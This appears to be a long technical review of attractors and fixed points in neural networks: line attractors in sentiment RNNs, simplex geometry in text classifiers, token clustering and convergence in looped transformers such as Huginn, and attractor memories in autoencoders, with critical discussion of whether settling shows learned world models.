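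The researchers also started the networks from states reached while reading test reviews, and gave them no further input. The state almost stopped changing within a few steps, and often it was barely changing to begin with. So the networks stay close to the line while they read, as part of their normal operation.

Training produced this arrangement. In an untrained LSTM, the states for the same reviews spread over many dimensions, but after training two or three dimensions captured about 90 per cent of the variation. An untrained network also has no way to push "delicious" and "mediocre" in opposite directions.

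### How the effect of a word lasts

To see how the line stores information, Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the update map near each fixed point with a linear approximation:

Δh′ ≈ J_rec Δh + J_inp x

Δh is the state's displacement from the fixed point before a word arrives, Δh′ is the displacement afterwards, and x is the list of numbers representing the word. J_rec is the Jacobian described earlier, which determines how much of the displacement carries over to the next step. J_inp is a similar table for the input, so J_inp x is the word's contribution to the new displacement.

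Most of this push soon disappears. Each later word multiplies its component along each eigenvector of J_rec by the corresponding eigenvalue, and nearly all the eigenvalues were too small to preserve anything for long. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. After 175 words, roughly the length of an average Yelp review, 84 per cent of the first word's push along the slowest direction remains. The figure is 17 per cent for a direction with a time constant of 100, and about one part in 40 million for a time constant of 10.

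The slowest direction also runs along the line of fixed points. A push in that direction therefore moves the state to a neighbouring fixed point, where it stays until another informative word arrives. The line points the same way as the readout weights, which convert the final state into the score, so any movement along it changes the score.

Together these steps give the contribution of a single word to the final score when k more words follow it:

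λᵏ (ℓ · J_inp x)(w · r)

The vector ℓ measures how much of the word's push lies in the slow direction, r is that direction, w is the list of readout weights, and λ is the eigenvalue, about 0.999. Since λᵏ stays fairly close to one throughout a typical review, a word adds roughly the same amount wherever it appears, and the score is roughly the sum of one fixed number per word. This also requires words to have similar effects all along the line, which they did. At every fixed point, positive words on average pushed the state one way, negative words the other, and neutral words had little effect.

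Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the network is "simply counting the number of positive and negative words used". In the vanilla network trained on Yelp, however, the state had an unstable oscillation. The linear approximation of the LSTM had an error of about 10 per cent at each step, and these errors built up over a whole review until it classified much less accurately than the LSTM itself. But a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so adding up the contributions of words is enough for most of the task.

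### Comparison with a word counter

A *bag-of-words* classifier learns one weight for each word, adds up the weights of all the words in a review, and classifies the review by whether the total is positive or negative. It ignores word order, but its accuracy on the three datasets was close to that of the recurrent networks.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
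| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |

The gated networks beat the word counter by about two percentage points on Yelp, but the word counter beats all four networks on IMDB. The IMDB result probably shouldn't be given much weight, because *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, the 2020 follow-up by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, lists 91.59 per cent for an LSTM on IMDB and 89.47 per cent for the word counter.

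A word counter misses the effect of "not", as two invented reviews show. In this example, "good" scores +1, "bad" scores −1, and every other word scores 0. The last column gives the total if "not" reverses the score of the word after it.

| Review | Word counter | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was not bad and the noodles were good. | −1 + 1 = 0 | +1 + 1 = +2 |
| The soup was not good and the noodles were bad. | +1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

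The two reviews contain exactly the same words, so no choice of weights could give them different totals. A real bag-of-words classifier would also have a weight for "not", but it would add that weight to both totals. A recurrent network would make the same mistake if it only moved its state along the line by a fixed amount for each word.

### Negation happens off the line

The 2019 study left this problem open, but suggested that the gated networks might have another mechanism for phrases like "not bad". In the follow-up, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first tested whether word order mattered by scrambling the words of the Yelp test reviews. The GRU's accuracy dropped by about 4 percentage points, to near the level of the word counter, while the vanilla network's accuracy changed little.

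They then trained a GRU on a toy language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the values of the next four. This network also had a line attractor, but the two modifiers pushed its state off the line. While the state was off the line, the network responded differently to words, so "bad" after "not" moved the state towards the positive end. The displacement lasted one step for "extremely" and four for "not", which matches the rules of the language.

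To find modifiers in real reviews, they took the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data and measured how much each one changed the GRU's response to the next word. The modifiers included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" and, less obviously, "two" and "poisoning". After "not" or "extremely", the state moved off the line and drifted back over five to ten words. Two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variation in where modifiers moved the state, with negating words on one side and emphasising words on the other.

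An intervention confirmed that the network uses these directions. When the researchers removed the modifier component from the state after every word, accuracy fell about as much as when they scrambled the reviews. Removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

The additional mechanism is simple enough to add to a word counter. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave the bag-of-words classifier 400 modifier words whose influence fades with distance. They also gave extra weight to the beginning and end of each review, which the GRU also emphasised. The classifier's accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about nine tenths of the gap to the GRU. The network still mostly counts words, with some local corrections.

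The original analysis missed how the network handles negation because it focused on the fixed points and the slowest direction. To handle negation, the network relies on its activity briefly moving away from the fixed points, in directions that don't appear in a plot of the two main dimensions of activity. A correct description of a network's attractors can therefore leave out an important part of what the network computes.

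### More than two categories

If a line stores the balance between two categories, a network with more categories should need more dimensions. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* that networks sorting news articles into three topics have a roughly triangular sheet of fixed points, with one topic at each corner. Most words hardly move the state, but "football" shifts it towards the sports corner. Four topics give a tetrahedron, and in general N unrelated categories give a *simplex*, the equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron in N − 1 dimensions. Aitken and colleagues confirmed this for up to ten categories in an artificial language.

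The attractor has one dimension fewer than the number of categories because the network's output depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 for three topics give the same probabilities as scores of 6, 3 and 2, so the network can discard the overall level. This doesn't apply when a text can have several labels. A network that classified comments separately for admiration and for approval needed a total for each, and in an artificial version of this task the fixed points formed a square.

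Networks predicting one to five stars had a flat sheet of fixed points with two dimensions, rather than the four expected for five unrelated categories. One dimension corresponded roughly to how favourable a word is and the other to how intense it is. "Horrible" therefore had a different effect from several repetitions of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars.

In a way, this is a discovery about how people express opinions, but Aitken and colleagues could also make it without looking inside a network. They tabulated how often each word appears in reviews with each rating, and used a standard statistical technique to show that two dimensions captured more than 95 per cent of the variation in the table. For the three news topics, the same procedure gave two dimensions and reproduced their triangular arrangement. So the shape of the attractor reflects regularities in word counts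 and is not evidence of anything deeper. A stronger penalty on large weights during training can also reduce the attractor's number of dimensions.

The simplex rule doesn't hold for every classification task. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) describes small networks trained to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as asking for the weather or playing music. The rule predicts six dimensions, but the number varied with the size of the network, and some networks did the task equally well with fewer. Each network had three to five separate attractors, as well as saddles, rather than a continuous sheet of fixed points. The final states still formed seven clear clusters, one for each type of request.

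A later paper by the same researchers, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), suggests that attractors can be seen as the centres of the regions that represent the request types. This is doubtful, because the researchers found at most five attractors for seven types, so at least two types have no attractor of their own. Requests are short, and the network's answer depends on where the state is when the request ends, so the state may never need to settle. The paper also covers a dataset of airline enquiries, 73.7 per cent of which are about flights. The network was 93.7 per cent accurate overall, but it represented request types in detail only where training data were plentiful. Most of the rare types merged into one dense region of its state space, and it never correctly identified a request about meals, which had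 only six training examples.

### Real but simple

The sentiment line is a real mechanism. Training produces it, it appears in several designs, and the networks' answers depend on it. But it tracks a running total of word values, and further evidence that the network uses the line would not show that this total is a richer description of the restaurant or the reviewer.

One might reply that the total is a minimal world model. The review is evidence of the reviewer's opinion, and the network's state recovers that opinion about 95 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues' definition requires only a simple match of this kind, not a large or detailed model.

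This reply is reasonable about the match, and the total also meets their causal condition, because the readout turns the position on the line into the score. But the total does badly on the condition that the model be learned, which excludes anything an equally simple function could compute directly from the data. A weighted word count is such a function, and it classifies 93.37 per cent of Yelp reviews correctly without any network state.

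The total also fails the emergence condition, which excludes anything easily read from the output. The network's task is to output a sentiment score, and the position on the line is very nearly that score. The star-rating networks come a little closer to passing because intensity was not part of their task. However, each of their five output scores is a linear function of the state, so simple arithmetic on the scores would recover the position on the sheet, including the intensity.

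The sideways displacement after "not" is more plausibly emergent, because nobody trained the network to report whether a negation is in force, and the score at that moment doesn't show it. But the displacement doesn't meet the test for being learned, because anyone can see from the input whether "not" was among the last few words. It is also a temporary state rather than an attractor.

The scrambled reviews help to distinguish a network that counts positive and negative words from one that models the reviewer's opinion. With the words in random order, the GRU still classified about 92 per cent of Yelp reviews correctly. A person would probably do quite well too, because satisfied customers use different words from dissatisfied ones. On this task, a network that modelled the reviewer would mostly give the same answers as one that counted words, so there is little in the data to make training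 favour the more elaborate solution.

A running total can be stronger evidence of emergence when the task doesn't ask for it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes ten features inside a language model that track how many characters have appeared in the current line of text. Each is active over its own range of positions, such as 35 to 55 characters. The model predicts the next token, which usually wouldn't reveal the position in the line, and the tokens it reads don't come with their lengths. This total is as simple as the one in the sentiment networks, but it is much harder to explain as a copy of the requested answer.

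## Do language models have attractors, and does training put them there?

A recurrent sentiment network applies the same update map to every word, so it makes sense to ask where repeated updates lead. An ordinary transformer works differently. It sends the state h through a stack of L layers, each with its own weights, and uses each layer once:

h₁ = F₁(h₀), h₂ = F₂(h₁), …, h_L = F_L(h_{L−1})

Strictly speaking, an ordinary transformer has no fixed points or attractors across its layers. A fixed point belongs to a single map that is applied repeatedly, but a transformer's L layers are different maps, each applied once. Layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged.

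Researchers often treat a transformer's layers as steps in time, with some reason. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites findings that a linear map relates the states of adjacent layers almost perfectly, and that removing many layers causes little loss. A stack of similar layers behaves somewhat like one map applied repeatedly, but its states need not settle. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the states of transformers oscillate from layer to layer instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors, whatever the subject matter or the size of the model. It suggests that the architecture causes this by alternating between attention (where tokens exchange information) and feed-forward steps (which process each token separately).

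### Clusters of concepts

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) proposes that ordinary language models have one or more attractors for each concept. Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including Harry Potter and Star Wars. The prompts shared almost no keywords, yet the model's states at layer 24 formed four clear clusters. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27. Chytas and Singh conjecture that the layers up to the one where the clusters form act as a contraction, which pulls the model's states for all prompts about a concept towards the same place.

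The "attractor" here is the average of the states for a concept's prompts at the chosen layer. That average is the centre of a cluster, and a cluster can have a centre whether or not anything pulls states towards it. The later layers also go on to change the states, so they do not stay at the centre.

To support the conjecture, Chytas and Singh fit a contraction of the form φ(V) = MV + t, where V is a state, and look for the M, the t and the number of repetitions that best carry the states at layer 0 to those at layer 24. But if the states at layer 24 form a tight cluster, a good fit is guaranteed. If M is zero and t is the cluster's average, φ sends every state to that average, and the only error is the cluster's spread. The best fit can't be worse than that, however the layers produced the cluster. φ also always has a fixed point, because they require it to be a contraction.

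The clusters are real and useful. When Chytas and Singh blocked answers whose states lay close to the stored averages for certain invented authors, they caught more than 90 per cent of the questions about those authors and left the model's other abilities largely intact. They also see partial evidence of a "fuzzy" understanding of the world, because the average for *The Lord of the Rings* is associated with words that were not in the prompts, such as "Auckland", a city near where the films were made. This is a claim about representational geometry, so it should be tested in the same way as the claim that a model represents the months as a circle. Texts about the films often mention New Zealand, so word associations could explain the link to Auckland.

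The term "basin" causes similar confusion when people use it for a cluster of activations surrounded by empty space. If pushing a state across the gap between two clusters abruptly changes the output, there is a sharp boundary in how the later layers respond to the state. A basin of attraction also requires that repeated updates carry every state inside the boundary to the same place.

### Recurring themes in conversation

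In normal use, a language model repeatedly adds a token to the text and takes the longer text as its next input. The "state" of this process is the text itself, and conversations might well drift towards certain themes from many different starting points. People have used the word "attractor" for this too, as in the "spiritual bliss attractor state" of the Claude models.

The online post *Mapping LLM attractor states* describes an attempt to find attractor states in DeepSeek v3. Its author gave the model 1,000 long conversations, each ending with a request to describe which part of the conversation felt "most alive right now". A separate model turned the answers into lists of numbers, and several statistical methods all indicated that the answers fell into five clusters.

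Each conversation got only one answer, so the experiment can't show whether answers move towards a cluster over time. The content of the answers also depended heavily on the conversations. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, which accounts for a cluster that the author labels "sensual / embodied". One commenter objected that the wording of the final request may have produced the clusters, and suggested testing a very different one. The author also acknowledges that the answers may not correspond to distinct internal states. The experiment therefore gives evidence about what the model writes, but not about whether anything inside it settles.

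### Tokens that merge

There is a more rigorous reason to expect attractors in transformers, though they are not attractors that stand for anything. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys what happens when the same attention step repeats indefinitely. The idealised model leaves out the feed-forward steps and represents each token as a point xᵢ on a sphere. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens:

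dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ), with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

The weights for each token add up to one. The function P keeps the token on the sphere, and β controls how strongly a token favours nearby tokens. In three or more dimensions, and for any non-negative β, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point. The proof shows that every other resting arrangement is a saddle.

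This can take a very long time. Suppose there are two tokens, 90 degrees apart. With β = 1, each gives the other a weight of 0.27, and the angle between them initially closes at about 31 degrees per unit of time (roughly one layer). With β = 10, the weight is only 0.00005 and the angle closes at about 0.005 degrees per unit, so after 48 layers the tokens would still look like two separate stable clusters. Rigollet calls such long-lived arrangements *metastable* and notes that several clusters are typical in practice.

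Simplified models with different assumptions have different end points. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds a large family of true fixed points with several clusters in a version where tokens don't attend to themselves. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) lets the attention change over time, as it does between real layers. In its simplified model, every trajectory, with at most one exception, ends at one of two opposite values.

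Rigollet shows that the tokens of a text also become more alike over 48 layers in ALBERT, a trained language model that reuses the same weights at every layer. But none of the theorems involves training or data. A single-point attractor would be useless to a language model, because the model can't tell words apart once all the tokens are identical. A trained transformer therefore has to do its useful computation before its tokens converge to that point.

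### What Huginn's states do

Looped models apply the same block of layers again and again, so "fixed point" and "attractor" have their ordinary meanings there. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one of the best known, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two initial layers convert the text into an input e. The state s starts as random noise, and a block R of four layers then updates it repeatedly:

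sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

Two final layers turn the last state into a prediction. The number of passes varied randomly during training and averaged 32. The training objective didn't reward convergence directly, but the design favours it. Geiping and colleagues started from noise and supplied e on every pass because earlier research had found that this promotes a steady state that doesn't depend on the starting point.

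Geiping and colleagues took the state after 128 passes as an approximate end point and measured how quickly each token's state approached it. Many tokens converged, though at different speeds, and the key words of a question were especially slow. Others behaved in more complicated ways. In a mathematics problem about a three-egg omelette, the state for the token "3" moved in an *orbit*. In another question, the state for "wrong" kept drifting in one direction, which they call a *slider*. The same patterns appeared when they restarted the model from different noise.

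Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model is learning to use these shapes to reason. An orbit might help it do arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, and it might use a slider to count the passes. Their evidence is plots of a few selected examples. A stronger test would be to disturb an orbit and see whether the arithmetic fails.

Blayney and colleagues later measured how common these patterns are by classifying the state of every token in a standard test set of school mathematics problems. Without any extra instructions, only about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The figure rose to 0.14 per cent with the long description of Huginn's character that Geiping and colleagues had put before their questions. With meaningless padding of the same length, it was 0.05 per cent, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. These percentages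 depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye, but orbits and sliders were rare under every setting they tried. Even if orbits do help Huginn with arithmetic, most of its arithmetic must rely on something else.

### Four looped models

The four looped models that Blayney and colleagues compared have design differences that matter. A "retrofitted" model is an existing language model, here one from the Llama family, that researchers trained further to loop some of its layers.

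| Model | Layers in the loop | Passes in training | Input supplied on every pass | State settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 on average | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | No |

The last column is based on the distance between each state and the state after 128 passes. This distance is zero at pass 128 in any model, even one that is still drifting, so only how early it becomes small is informative. In the three models that settled, it became small within a few passes.

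Step size alone can be misleading. Ouro's steps also became small, although its state never settled. For example, a state could move by 1 on the first pass, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. By pass 128 it moves by less than 0.01, but the total distance it travels still grows without limit.

A short argument shows why every layer of the block settles once the block as a whole does. Suppose the block has three layers, B₁, B₂ and B₃, and that running all three in order returns the state X to itself:

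B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X

Applying B₁ to both sides of B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X gives B₁(B₃(B₂(Y))) = Y, where Y = B₁(X) is the state after the first layer. So Y is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. Likewise, the state after the second layer is a fixed point of the loop started two layers later. These are the separate fixed points that Blayney and colleagues observed. Each layer's attention pattern also stops changing, because it depends on a state that stays the same from one pass through the loop to the next.

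### Why a contraction always settles

A general theorem by the mathematician Stefan Banach guarantees a fixed point under conditions that have nothing to do with reasoning, so a model that settles has not necessarily finished reasoning. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes fixed points as stable representations that "signify the completion of the reasoning process".

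Suppose an update map F takes a closed region of the state space into itself, and for some number κ below one, any two states x and y in the region satisfy

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ κ‖x − y‖.

Then F has exactly one fixed point in the region, and repeated updates lead to it from every starting state there. Each step is at most κ times as long as the one before, so if the first step has length s, the total distance is at most s + κs + κ²s + … = s/(1 − κ). Since this is finite, the state must approach a limit, and F leaves the limit unchanged. There can't be a second fixed point, because F would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both where they are.

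For example, the rule z′ = 0.5z + e, where e is a number that stands for the input, halves the distance between any two states and has its fixed point at 2e. The table compares it with z′ = 0.5z, where the input only sets the starting value.

| Pass | e = 3, start at 10 | e = 3, start at −10 | e = −1, start at 10 | Input 3 used only as the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 4 | 1.5 |
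| 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 5 | −1.25 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 6.02 | 5.94 | −1.95 | 0.01 |

When the rule adds the input on every pass, the state forgets where it started but keeps a record of the input. When the input only sets the starting value, the state forgets that too. The rule therefore shares several of Huginn's notable properties. It settles, the end point depends on the input, and different starts lead to the same place. It knows nothing about the world, and nobody trained it. (The re-encoding map of an autoencoder can also be a contraction, with the same guarantee.)

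### Networks that have learned nothing

A real transformer block is not a simple contraction like this one, so we need experiments to learn whether an untrained looped model settles. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights, using the different arrangements of *normalisation* (rescaling activations to a standard size) found in Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models. They ran each arrangement with and without the input supplied on every pass, and averaged the results over five sets of random weights.

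Most of the arrangements settled at stable fixed points when they received the input on every pass, but none did otherwise. These networks had never processed a sentence, so learning can't have produced their fixed points.

Ouro's arrangement, however, was unstable even with the repeated input. In models with 16 layers, some sets of random weights led to oscillation under the arrangement that normalises only the input to each attention or feed-forward step. Without the repeated input, the state under that arrangement grew without limit. It still looked stable by one measure, because each new contribution became too small relative to the state to change its direction. A relative threshold can also make growth look like convergence. If a state grows by 1 on every pass, the change falls below 2 per cent of its size after about 50 passes, even though the state never settles. Huginn rescales its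 states, which prevents this kind of growth, so the problem doesn't undermine the measurements of its convergence.

Yang and colleagues also found that the placement of normalisation matters in small models after training. They trained looped transformers to add four-digit numbers, with three types of normalisation in each of four positions. The type made little difference, but the running state drifted far away as the number of passes increased unless the normalisation rescaled it. With rescaling, the state stayed bounded and settled, often at a fixed point that gave poor answers.

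The random-weight experiment greatly weakens convergence as evidence of a world model. Suppose that 95 per cent of looped models of a certain design settle if they have a world model, and 90 per cent settle if they don't. Seeing one settle would raise the probability that it has a world model only from 50 to 51 per cent. These figures are invented, but the experiment makes it plausible that models without a world model would often settle if their design supplies the input on every pass. Ouro's failure to settle isn't good evidence against a world model either, because its design was unstable before training.

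### The spectral radius

Blayney and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why repeated input helps. They write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Be + R(xₜ, e),

where A and B are matrices and R now stands for everything nonlinear, including attention. If we drop R, the usual eigenvalue test applies to A, and the state settles if the *spectral radius* of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one.

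Without repeated input, the state carries over to the next pass, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly one. With repeated input, the model joins the state and the input, which have D numbers each, and multiplies the combined list by a random matrix to get D numbers. A is the half of that matrix that acts on the state. If its entries have standard deviation σ, its spectral radius approaches σ√D as D grows. Xavier initialisation, a common way of setting initial weights, makes this about 0.82, so the linear part is stable before training begins.

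The recurrence was stable in the trained models that Blayney and colleagues measured, with a spectral radius of 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama and between 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. They also trained small versions of Parcae with A replaced by a single number that they chose. At 0.25, the state stayed stable for up to 128 passes, although training had used at most 16. At 1.0, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the training range. So the designer can decide whether the state is stable by setting one number, whatever the training data contain.

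The argument leaves out R, which performs most of the model's computation. It also doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the running state. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that, in looped models trained on Sudoku, the full loop had a spectral radius below one in every model that converged, but the linear part alone often had a radius above one. Removing the final normalisation sharply increased the full loop's radius. So normalisation can stabilise a loop whose linear part would be unstable by itself.

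Even for the full loop, the spectral radius describes only what happens eventually, and only near the fixed point where researchers measure it. Consider the matrix

[0.5 10]
[0 0.5]

Both eigenvalues of the matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] are 0.5, yet it turns the displacement (0, 1) into (10, 0.5). The displacement takes eight passes to shrink below its original size, twice as many as Ouro's training used. Changing the zero to 0.025 raises one eigenvalue to 1. In matrices of this kind, eigenvalues well below 1 therefore don't show how small a change in the weights would make the loop unstable. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own measurements.

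### What training changes

Training can still determine where a fixed point is. If we add a trainable weight w to the earlier rule, it becomes z′ = 0.5z + we, and its fixed point is 2we. The factor 0.5 guarantees that a fixed point exists, but w determines where it is and how much it moves when the input changes. Anything the network has learned is therefore in w. In a real looped model, training similarly adjusts how the final state depends on the text; with random weights, that dependence is arbitrary.

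Training can also remove convergence that the design would otherwise favour. Huang and colleagues trained models of Huginn's type, with the input supplied on every pass, using exactly five passes. They then ran the models for 64 passes and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose by more than 25 per cent when training had adjusted the weights through all five passes, but by at most 2 per cent when it had adjusted them through only the last two. A plausible reason is that the full method can tune all five passes together to produce a good state on the fifth, while the shorter method has to improve whatever state the earlier passes produce.

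Whether a trained model settles depends on both its architecture and its training method, and we can't infer much from either about what the model represents. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes starting from noise and repeating the input as ways to push a model towards a fixed point that depends on the input, instead of letting it memorise a number of passes. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that keep refining the state until it almost stops changing, and cites Blayney and colleagues' results as a sign that looped models often approximate a fixed-point computation. That may be a good basis for designing models, but untrained models settle too, so convergence alone doesn't show that the computation represents anything.

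The contents of the states provide better evidence of learning. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes to choose the right answers to multiple-choice science questions from Huginn's states. The probes' accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first ten passes and then levelled off. This suggests that the state gains useful information as it moves towards the fixed point. To credit training with the improvement, we would want to check that the same kind of probe doesn't improve in a looped model with random weights.

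Useful computation also doesn't require a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads across the text at each layer, and compared this pattern in looped models with the pattern in ordinary transformers. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.47 for Ouro, which doesn't settle, and −0.24 for Huginn, which does. So a loop doesn't have to settle to organise its attention somewhat like an ordinary transformer, and settling doesn't guarantee that it will.

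Developers disagree about whether looped models should have fixed points. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Loopie, which they call the most powerful open-source looped transformer to date. Loopie applies each layer only twice before moving on to the next, so its states have little opportunity to settle. Anything it has learned about the world probably doesn't depend on reaching an attractor.

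## Do a network's attractors hold general knowledge or stored examples?

Even if we can infer little about what a network has learned from the fact that it settles, we can examine the states it settles on. Autoencoders are convenient because we can decode every latent state into an image. The encoder E compresses an image x to a latent state z = E(x), and the decoder D rebuilds the image from z. Training adjusts both to make D(E(x)) as close as possible to x, usually by minimising the squared difference between their pixels. The width of the autoencoder's *bottleneck*, k, is the number of values in z.

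An analyst can feed the output back in as the next input, either as an image, x′ = D(E(x)), or as a latent state, z′ = E(D(z)). The two versions have matching fixed points, since E(x\*) is a fixed point in latent space whenever x\* is one in image space. Fumero and colleagues draw an arrow from each latent state z to E(D(z)) and call the collection of arrows a *latent vector field*. Following the arrows leads to the attractors, which the decoder can turn into images. If these are copies of training images, the network has stored examples. If they are new images that resemble many training images, it may have stored something more general.

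### Training images as attractors

In 1982 John Hopfield proposed networks whose attractors serve as memories, so that a damaged pattern settles into the complete one. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, showed that very large autoencoders do this without being designed to. They trained a network with ten layers of 1,024 units on 500 small photographs until the error fell below 10⁻⁸.

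At that error every photograph is practically a fixed point, but a fixed point need not be an attractor. A network that returned every input unchanged would have no error, and every image would be a fixed point that attracts nothing. To test whether they were attractors, Radhakrishnan and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each of the 500 photographs, and found them all smaller than one in absolute value. Repeated updates restored many photographs even after the researchers corrupted half the image. Some badly damaged photographs turned into a different but similar one.

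They then started the network from 40,000 unfamiliar photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the 500 training images. When given a new picture and run repeatedly, this network returns one of its training images. Some of their other autoencoders had extra attractors. The method also works for sequences. When they trained a network to turn each of 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* into the next, the frames became an attracting cycle, and the network played them in order when started from noise.

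Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that an autoencoder trained on a single example stores it as an attractor. The proof can't simply be extended to several examples. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) analyses very wide networks and finds that, with several examples, whether attractors form depends on the size of the input values.

### Why re-encoding contracts

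Fumero and colleagues studied autoencoders under more ordinary conditions and argue that these also tend to contract, at least near their training images. One reason is that networks tend to shrink the spread of their inputs even before training. When they fed 1,000 random inputs to each of 12 standard image networks with random weights, the outputs were less spread out than the inputs in every case. Shrinkage on average is weaker than contraction, which requires every pair of states to move closer together, but the result fits the earlier finding that looped models with random weights often settle.

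*Weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights, also makes a network more likely to shrink small displacements. It tends to reduce how much each layer can stretch them, but doesn't guarantee that every layer shrinks them. With the usual activation functions, a network can stretch a small displacement by at most the product of its layers' maximum stretch factors. If each of ten layers shrinks every displacement to at most 0.9 of its length, the whole network shrinks it to at most 0.35 of its length.

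Data augmentation works more locally. Engineers often add noise to an image, or hide parts of it, and train the network to produce the clean original. The network must give nearly the same output for the image and its damaged versions, so the map becomes flat in the directions of the damage.

Fumero and colleagues also list the bottleneck, but their argument for it is less convincing. An image may have thousands of pixels, and a bottleneck of width k lets through at most k independent directions of variation, which flattens the map in image space. But the latent space has only k directions to begin with, and the network could preserve all of them. In an example from their appendix, a linear autoencoder that reaches the best possible solution re-encodes every latent state as itself, so it has no attractors however narrow its bottleneck. A bottleneck probably makes latent states converge only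 when combined with a penalty or the network's nonlinearity.

### Movement towards common images

Where the movement leads is easiest to work out for an autoencoder trained to remove noise. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that if the noise has a small variance σ², the best reconstruction r(x) satisfies

r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇log p(x).

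Here p(x) is the density of the data, which is high where images like x are common, and ∇log p(x) points in the direction that increases this density fastest. Each update therefore moves the image towards more common images. The result assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent any function, and perfect training.

With little data, the hills may just be the training examples. Suppose that images have one pixel and the training set consists of two examples, −1 and +1. The network receives one of them with noise added and has to guess the original. Its best guess is the average of the two examples, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the input, and this works out to

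r(x) = tanh(x/σ²).

This is the single unit from the beginning of the report, with w = 1/σ². If σ² = 0.5, then w = 2 and the attractors are ±0.96, close to the two examples. If σ² = 2, then w = 0.5 and the only attractor is zero, the average of the examples. Such an attractor is a *prototype*, a point that represents a group of examples without copying any of them. The two cases use the same data and differ only in the strength of the smoothing.

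Zero is also a fixed point when w = 2, although it lies between the examples, where data are rarest. *Representation Learning* (2012) warns that an image the network reproduces perfectly need not be a common one, because the density has zero slope at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Applying the map repeatedly avoids this problem, because the fixed point at the minimum repels nearby states.

Fumero and colleagues extend the idea from noise removal to any autoencoder that contracts locally and fits its data well. They state informally that the latent movement is proportional to the gradient of the log-density of latent states. Their formal proof shows only that the angle between the two is under 90 degrees, so the state moves toward higher density but not necessarily by the steepest route. The proof assumes that the map contracts throughout a region containing all its fixed points. By the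 contraction theorem, such a region can have only one fixed point, so strictly the result doesn't apply to a network with many attractors, though something like it may hold within each basin. The proof also assumes that the latent states of the data are concentrated at the fixed points, which is much of what we want to find out.

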